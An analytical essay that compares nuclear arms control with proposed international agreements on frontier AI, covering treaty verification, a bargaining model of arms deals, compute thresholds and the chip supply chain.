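# Is AI harder or easier to coordinate on than nuclear weapons?

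## How nuclear weapons are controlled and what an AI agreement would control

Since the 1960s governments have used treaties to limit who may have nuclear weapons, how many the largest powers may deploy and where anyone may test them. The limits have gaps, and states have broken or abandoned several. These treaties are still the fullest record of rivals holding back from a weapon that each thought vital to its security, and many proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from them. This makes sense only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the features that let such agreements work. Coordination here means that states or firms hold back from something each could do alone, on condition that the others hold back too, so a country that regulates its own AI companies for its own reasons is not coordinating.

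### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons entered politics in 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recount that leading AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear industry around the world.

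*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, going back to at least 2015, that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when physicists and officials first tried to control a weapon that did not yet exist. Others cover deterrence and arms races, or international bodies and treaties. A newer group examines domestic rules on reactor safety.

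Few of these authors want to copy a nuclear institution outright. Hatz finds that many borrow vocabulary from the nuclear case. One proposal reworks mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the computers it depends on. Authors also draw warnings from nuclear history, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American scheme for international control of atomic energy. Some justify discussing equally drastic schemes for AI by noting that statesmen once took such plans seriously.

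Hatz argues that we can learn as much from the differences between nuclear weapons and AI as from the similarities. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software, it helps to know that before building an agency around it. Her best example is the proposed "IAEA for AI". Many studies concluded that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and part of the field then turned to the computer chips that AI needs, which inspectors can at least count.

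Hatz's argument is sound within limits, but her method favours it. She reviewed only works that set out to draw nuclear lessons and made recommendations, and she left out discussions of the analogy that did not engage closely with a nuclear case. Her review is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison once they have decided it is useful than of how often it misleads. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, and they would rather learn from agreements on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Yet they reach that view by comparing AI with nuclear weapons point by point, which is roughly what Hatz recommends.

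### Two systems of nuclear control

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and centrifuges have to raise that share to roughly 90 per cent for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the spent fuel. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put world stocks at 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, with Russia and the United States holding more than nine-tenths of the uranium.

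A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, even if it has the expertise. Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to let inspectors monitor their material, and states that have them have at times agreed to let each other count missiles. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that writers on AI tend to conflate these two arrangements. Both involve verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The IAEA verifies what happens inside a state, checking that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states and lets each party judge whether the other is keeping to the negotiated terms.

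The first system rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament by the five. Safeguards work like an audit. The state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors visit to take measurements and samples, which they compare with the declaration. Seals and cameras are used to monitor the material between visits. The aim is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of material in time to respond.

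An audit of declared material can miss a programme that a state keeps secret. In 1991 inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been visiting declared sites. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model for an additional agreement under which states report on much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to places they have not declared as nuclear sites (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

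The second system began with limits that the superpowers could check from a distance. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. So in 1963 they allowed underground tests to continue and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where their own sensors would detect a violation. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972 that restricted anti-missile defences and stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections.

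That changed in 1987, when the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors visited bases and destruction sites to confirm this. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and had a 74-page inspection protocol. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and simplified the inspections.

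In the mature system that Mayhew and colleagues describe, the parties regularly exchanged data on every missile and bomber the treaty covered, and each could follow an item from its entry into the accounts until its destruction or conversion. Inspectors visited bases at short notice to check a sample of the data against what was there. Under some treaties, they also kept a permanent watch at the gates of missile factories. The parties counted delivery vehicles because a warhead in storage cannot be used in a surprise attack, and they accounted for warheads mostly through counting rules.

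### The record so far

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has 191 parties, including many rich industrial countries that could have built a bomb and did not. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. But Kristensen and Korda point out that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The stockpile available for use grew by roughly 130 over the previous year, to 9,745, and China's arsenal grew from about 600 to about 620.

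The system between rivals is in worse condition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Its data exchanges had stopped three years earlier, when Russia suspended its participation and the United States then withheld its own data. President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits after it expired. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor have begun with either Russia or China. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control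 talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that a model the two superpowers built for themselves can work for three nuclear peers.

Safeguards inside states have lasted better. The IAEA has applied them in as many as 190 countries, although in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states they cover only selected facilities. The serious breach is in Iran. In May 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, or nearly ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the following month. A year later, the news site Al-Monitor (2026) reported that inspectors had still not returned to those sites and that Iran had not told them what had become of the stock.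 The IAEA (2026) had warned Tehran in January that without access it could not rule out diversion of the material. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency's measurements had worked until inspectors lost access, which no measuring technique can replace.

Diplomacy around the NPT has stalled as well. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they ended four weeks of talks without an agreed text, for the third conference in a row. The final dispute was over a paragraph about Iran. The UN's disarmament chief said afterwards that the treaty's obligations continue, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

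*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), from Uppsala University, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, on weapons of every kind, by how the parties checked compliance. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The sorting is rough, because it groups SALT with the inspected treaties although SALT relied on satellites alone. But the drop after the 1990s is too steep for that to matter much, and it is consistent with individual cases such as the 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia, which set new warhead limits but had no verification provisions.

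### What goes into an AI model

The most capable AI models also depend on scarce, specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. Data and algorithms matter just as much, but they are information, which leaves no shipping records. The proposals in Hatz's review that borrow from nuclear material control mostly focus on chips because they are physical objects that a few firms make and sell.

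Developers run the chips in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and internal wiring to operate many thousands of them together. The wiring is important because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so the same number of chips scattered across ordinary offices would be far less useful.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The model begins as a long list of random numbers. A program feeds it text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this trillions of times. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For the usual designs, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is how many of the model's numbers are used for each fragment and D is how many fragments it trains on. (Each number takes about two operations to make the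 prediction and four to work out the correction.) If N is one trillion and D is 20 trillion, the run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips finish in eight weeks, while 100 chips need 76 years. An agreement can therefore set a compute threshold, a training-run size above which certain duties apply, that should cover large projects but not university laboratories.

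Training produces the model's weights, a list of numbers stored in a computer file. Whoever has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. A nuclear bomb can't be copied this way, so a thief would have only the bomb they stole.

Running a model, called inference, means using its finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model answers so many people that inference fills whole data centres. Inference uses largely the same chips as training. The two have also become harder to separate, because developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and training them on the successful attempts.

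### Three agreements, from least to most demanding

Proposed AI agreements differ greatly in what they would require, so a feature of the technology that would make one unworkable may matter little for another. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most proposals fall into three kinds.

The mildest option is **advance warning**, in which each party tells the others before it begins a training run above a compute threshold. Klyman and Piliero suggest the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. It requires each navy to notify the other of dangerous manoeuvres but doesn't restrict ships or weapons. New START's routine notifications were similar. Since a party may carry out any run it likes, it has less reason to cheat, and the others can tolerate weaker checks. However, warning doesn't slow anyone down, and it might even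 hurry a rival who learns that a large run is about to start.

A **cap on the size of training runs** would ban runs above a set threshold. Parties could keep their chips, sell access to existing models and train new ones up to the threshold, much as START left each side thousands of warheads. Each party would need to know where the others' large clusters of chips are, whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, and whether anyone has split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that these checks could be made no harder than those already managed for nuclear weapons, if they focus on hardware and the technical work starts early. Unlike a warhead limit, a cap would also become less restrictive as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient, a run at the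 limit yields what once took three times as much computation, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

The most demanding agreement would be a **halt to frontier development**, under which nobody builds a model more capable than those that already exist. Large training runs would stop, and probably much other work too, since developers can also improve a model with better algorithms or by further training weights they already have. The parties would first have to agree on how to measure capability. The halt would also have to include everyone able to reach the frontier, because a single holdout could take the lead. South Africa is a closer nuclear parallel than most of the NPT's other non-nuclear members, which pledged to forgo weapons they had never had. It built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then, in the 1990s, gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere" so that inspectors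 could reconstruct the whole programme and satisfy themselves that nothing remained.

A cap or a halt on AI would combine the two types of agreement that Panda and McKeon distinguish. It would have to bind the United States and China, so it would be an agreement between rivals, like START. But much of the evidence would be in commercial data centres, and civilian industry is checked through safeguards. The nuclear system never fully combined the two. Inspectors under the arms treaties went to missile bases and missile factories, and no nuclear agreement has put the entire civilian nuclear industry of the United States, Russia or China under routine inspection. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in all three countries.

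## What makes an arms agreement hold

A cap on training runs would bring a rival's inspectors into data centres that may also do intelligence or military work. Governments faced this kind of difficulty long before AI. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by limiting their weapons together, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of bargaining between two states.

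Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let their rivals inspect them, since a state that isn't arming could prove it that way. Because such proof is possible, they find the familiar explanation for why arms agreements fail, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete.

### A deal between two states

In the model, state B could build a new weapon and state A would like to stop it. In each period they bargain over how to divide something, such as territory or influence. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in the weapon, and A can't see that decision. The investment succeeds or fails by chance. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may pick up signs of the attempt, and B can try again.

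Without a deal, B invests and A either tolerates this or acts against it, and both outcomes are wasteful. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of arming, and the two return to the wasteful outcome if it catches B cheating. B will keep to such a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Patience: what a payoff next period is worth, compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
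| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds within one period | 0.05, then 0.10 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to be worked out |
| S | Value the deal saves by sparing both sides the costs of arming or conflict | 2, then 1 |
| k | What one period of arming costs B | 0.1 |
| W | What B can expect once it has the weapon | W − V = 10 |
| V | What B can expect if A catches and punishes it | W − V = 10 |

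The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk by cheating. B loses it if the weapon appears (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and A notices (probability τ(1 − λ)). S is the largest reward A can offer without being worse off than with no deal.

In the example, the two states are dividing something worth 1 in each period, or 20 over the whole future at this level of patience, so S is a tenth of that total. With λ at 0.05, B's temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.375, and the deal holds if A has at least a 0.16 chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If B gets better at building the weapon in secret and λ rises to 0.10, A needs a 0.39 chance.

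If arming also earns B 0.1 per period instead of costing 0.1, A needs a 0.50 chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming costs something, so a negative k goes beyond their model, but it is a simple way to represent a technology that firms develop for profit. If arming costs 0.1 again and S falls to 1, the required chance is 0.88. If S is 1 and arming earns 0.1, the required chance is greater than 1, so no monitoring would be good enough.

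The example holds the punishment values fixed while the other numbers change. In the full model the punishment values would change with them, and one such link matters for AI. If A would have tolerated B's arming, a deal saves only the cost of that arming, and it saves nothing when the arming pays for itself. An agreement to give up a profitable technology therefore needs some other source of value, such as avoiding a war or an accident that would hurt both sides.

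An AI agreement between the United States and China would also have to restrain both countries. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can each arm and monitor the other. The main results still hold, but the two states now have to share the saving, S. If they are identical, each can count on half. With λ at 0.10 and a total saving of 2, each would need a 0.88 chance of detecting the other's arming, compared with 0.39 in a one-sided deal.

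### What else the inspectors see

A state can watch a rival from outside, with satellites and spies. If this doesn't reveal enough to show whether the rival is complying, the rival can admit inspectors or hand over records. But access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that the other side could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for a banned weapon may also learn how to attack the base.

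An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet a security requirement as well as the condition above. A could use what it learns to attack or arm, and B could shut the inspectors out and build the weapon. If what each could get this way, added together, is more than the two states have to divide, no division can keep both in the deal. This limits how much B can safely reveal. For example, A might need a 0.39 chance of detection. If B can safely reveal enough to give A a 0.60 chance, any inspection scheme that gives A a chance between those two figures will work. If B's limit is 0.30, there will be no agreement, although both states would be better off with one.

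In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. B would have no reason to refuse even the most thorough inspection. If A learned of any cheating immediately, it could respond just as quickly and effectively as it would have without a deal. So A would risk nothing by trying, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In this model, fear of cheating prevents agreements only because the inspections needed to detect it would also reveal information that endangers B.

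However, the proof assumes that periods are short, so that B has only a small chance of finishing the weapon before A can react. Even perfect detection is little use if it comes too late, so for AI the timing of the evidence matters as much as its quality. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

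### Iraq, battleships and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of history. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive United Nations inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also guarded Saddam's life. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

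This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to avoid permanent inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one, so the naval treaties worked without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied supervisors had policed this in Germany after the First World War, and even the French admitted that it had worked. But Britain would not accept permanent inspection at home, because its stocks of war material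 had run so low that inspectors would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could instead have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell them apart. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the ban would have badly hurt the civilian economy. The model doesn't cover bargains of this type. A cap on AI training runs would be one, because it restricts commercial models to limit dangerous ones.

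During the Cold War, better satellites made some agreements possible without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers that would be verified by inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too. The SALT negotiators later succeeded with a similar idea because satellites could by then photograph missile silos. They also limited launchers rather than missiles, because satellites could count launchers.

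The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until officials considered what Soviet inspectors could ask to see in America. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no inspections. The final treaty confined inspectors to declared sites and the gate of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory also made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned one. American engineers developed a scanner that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage through the canister, without revealing the rest of the design.

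By then Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. They had come to believe that their generals were hiding disorder and incompetence rather than military strength. Since the scanner and this change of view arrived together, we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone. But the case does show that negotiators can ease the trade-off by designing a narrower measurement.

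Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time, and officials had other motives for what they said. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. I would give the percentage little weight, but the contrast between battleships and aircraft is convincing, since the same governments negotiated over both in the same years.

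### AI in the model's terms

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons change several of these quantities. Scarce chips keep λ low, because a state must secretly gather a great many before it can begin. Easy copying raises λ, because a thief can skip the training run. It also raises V by weakening punishment, since bombing a data centre does not destroy copies held elsewhere. AI earns revenue while firms develop it, which can make k negative, and the hope of a decisive advantage increases W − V. Patience, δ, depends more on the governments than on the technology. The model has only two actors, so it does not account for differences in the number of capable actors.

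λ can also rise while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models but go on adding chips, and Gan assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Two years into the pause it needs less than six. The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the beginning.

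The dates depend on payoffs and growth rates that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism is more robust. If chips keep accumulating, a pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting chips as well. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it might expose, so the model understates the drawbacks of monitoring.

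The τ a rival can achieve from outside depends on how visible the facilities are, and inspectors can add more to it when forbidden uses are easy to tell from permitted ones. Both depend on how hard a state tries to hide its work as well as on the technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on defeating the checks. Politics also affects how high τ has to be. In the test-ban talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a technical calculation.

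The trade-off could be severe for AI. Daley explains that to check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run itself. These could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better analysis, including by AI, would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records. A government that fears this will hand over less, and its rival will then demand more access to settle its remaining doubts. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since applied the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely integrated that monitoring would expose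 both military and economic secrets.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the problem by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it complied. Both sides would have to trust that party, which the experience with inspectors in Iraq suggests may be difficult. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes giving this role to the chips, by adding mechanisms that confirm a rule has been kept without disclosing the rest of the computation, much like the scanner at the missile factory. Governments would still need to trust the chips, and a state that suspected a hidden back door would have the same problem as one that suspected an inspector of spying.

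Shared danger, which increases S, is the feature that most clearly favours agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs that could each gain by winning an AI race but would both suffer if it ended in a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. The more an agreement reduces the chance of either outcome, the more a party loses by abandoning it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be so valuable that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets.

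The model supports this argument if both governments believe that the winner of the race would suffer too. W is then lower as well, and a rival's secrets are worth less because they help to win a race that is not worth winning. A government that expects to win safely would see much less benefit in the treaty and much more in cheating.

### Two checklists

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses a list of conditions instead of a formal model, and divides them into desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "horribleness", by which they mean cruelty, indiscriminate harm or a threat to stability. It is feasible when the rules are clear, states can comply and verify one another's compliance, and few countries need to take part. Compliance then rests mainly on reciprocity, the fear that a rival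 will answer a violation in kind.

Their main example of desirability is the contrast between chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have kept them because they are so useful, while most have given up chemical weapons. The ability to comply matters because accidents can end restraint. Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out such cases, since A never receives a false alarm, but they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

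Lamberth and Scharre doubt that states could ban all military AI, but think they might be able to limit particular uses. Software is especially hard to inspect because a state can install a forbidden version as soon as the inspectors leave, so Lamberth and Scharre also consider limits on large concentrations of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already published a longer version of the checklist, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which adds that every condition can change as a technology develops.

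The checklist is useful for finding weak points in a proposal, but it doesn't show how much strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. The US–Soviet treaties had complicated rules and covered immensely valuable weapons, and the paper attributes their success partly to only two countries having to agree. The checklist also has no separate condition for the civilian income that an agreement would sacrifice. The horribleness condition mostly concerns what a weapon does to other people, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI is that its builder could lose control of it.

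Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes the broadest case that AI is the harder problem. The paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the worst on every one. The nuclear comparison runs as follows:

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, but only military | Extreme, both military and economic |
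| Civilian and military uses | Separable by enrichment level | Inseparable |
| Verification | Inspectors can observe materials | Software is unobservable |
| Effect on reputation | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available for controls | Decades | Years |
| Motives for development | Military | Military and economic |

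The score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. The rows on strategic value, civilian uses and motives largely reflect the same fact, that AI is useful throughout the economy. The verification row treats AI purely as software, although Dasdan discusses monitoring chips elsewhere in the paper and objects mainly that more efficient training will make this less effective over time. Dasdan also rates the entry barriers "low" but estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

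The table also omits the danger that AI poses to whoever builds it. Dasdan uses that danger elsewhere in the paper to argue that even the winner of an AI race could end up worse off than under mutual restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the eight rows describe how tempting cheating is and how hard it is to detect, but leave out most of S, the value that an agreement would save.

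## Scarce inputs and the number of capable actors

How easily a state can arm in secret depends first on the inputs it needs, which are fissile material for a nuclear weapon and mainly AI chips for a frontier model. Each comes from a long supply chain, which an agreement can try to control at its bottleneck.

### From ore to bomb metal

Uranium ore is too plentiful to be the bottleneck in building a bomb. More than a dozen countries mine it, and Kazakhstan supplies about two-fifths of the total. Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, roughly one ten-thousandth of annual world production.

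Chemical plants turn the ore into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, and each machine passes gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next. Another plant turns the enriched gas into metal. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom in Russia, CNNC in China, Orano in France, and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners. But a weapons programme can be tiny by commercial standards. Between 5,000 and 7,000 early-model centrifuges can enrich enough uranium in a year for one bomb, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built their own enrichment plants.

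The plutonium route to a bomb requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. About thirty countries operate power reactors, but only a handful separate plutonium. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules on what they would sell and to whom.

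### From lithography machine to server

The chip supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. It has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines this year and plans 30 per cent more in 2027 (ASML 2026). According to *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois 2026), ASML has told investors that its machines are sold out through 2028.

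Export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Chinese factories use an older generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and have to print each fine layer in several passes. This raises costs, and Liu (2026) explains in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the technique has a limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

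The next step is fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Samsung and Intel also have EUV factories but a much smaller share of this market. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million.

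SMIC's factories are still large. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates their capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC gave all of it to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Huawei could have tens of millions of processor dies a year. It will make far fewer chips than that because it doesn't have enough memory.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's output in 2026. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but will probably use up the last of them this year. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only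 about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

To compare such different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million, so by this measure Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Google is the other very large source, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents.

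Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then build the chips into servers and sell them to cloud firms, resellers and other businesses around the world. An agreement that starts at the factory therefore involves only a few firms, while one that starts with the finished servers requires finding thousands of owners.

The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips has a single supplier at its narrowest point, whereas about a dozen states have built uranium enrichment plants. By that measure, these chips are harder to produce independently than bomb material.

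### Whether chips are the uranium of AI

Much of the case for treating chips this way comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), which Hatz cites for the parallel with fissile material. They argue that large amounts of compute are detectable, because data centres are big and use a lot of electricity, and quantifiable, because chips have known speeds. Compute is also excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold it from someone, which is impossible with a published algorithm. The concentrated supply chain makes this practical.

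AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that AI has no excludable input. In this view, the nuclear system is an export cartel that works because its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chips can't be controlled this way, because smugglers already move them in bulk, Chinese firms will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

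The article overstates how easily states can be denied fissile material. It describes enriched uranium and plutonium as scarce minerals, but both are manufactured products, and a determined state can make them from ore that is easy to find. The NPT also covers many states that a cartel could no longer stop. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, and keeps it under safeguards. Exclusion helped limit the number of nuclear powers, but Japan's restraint is full coordination because it already has the material.

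A better objection is that chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium. Each bomb uses up fissile material, so a state's stock limits how many bombs it can have, but the same chips can be used for one training run after another. Counting a state's chips shows how fast it could train models but not how many it has already trained, just as counting its centrifuges shows how fast it could enrich uranium but not how much it has already enriched. A hidden stock of chips is therefore worse than a hidden stock of uranium of the same relative size, because the chips can keep training models.

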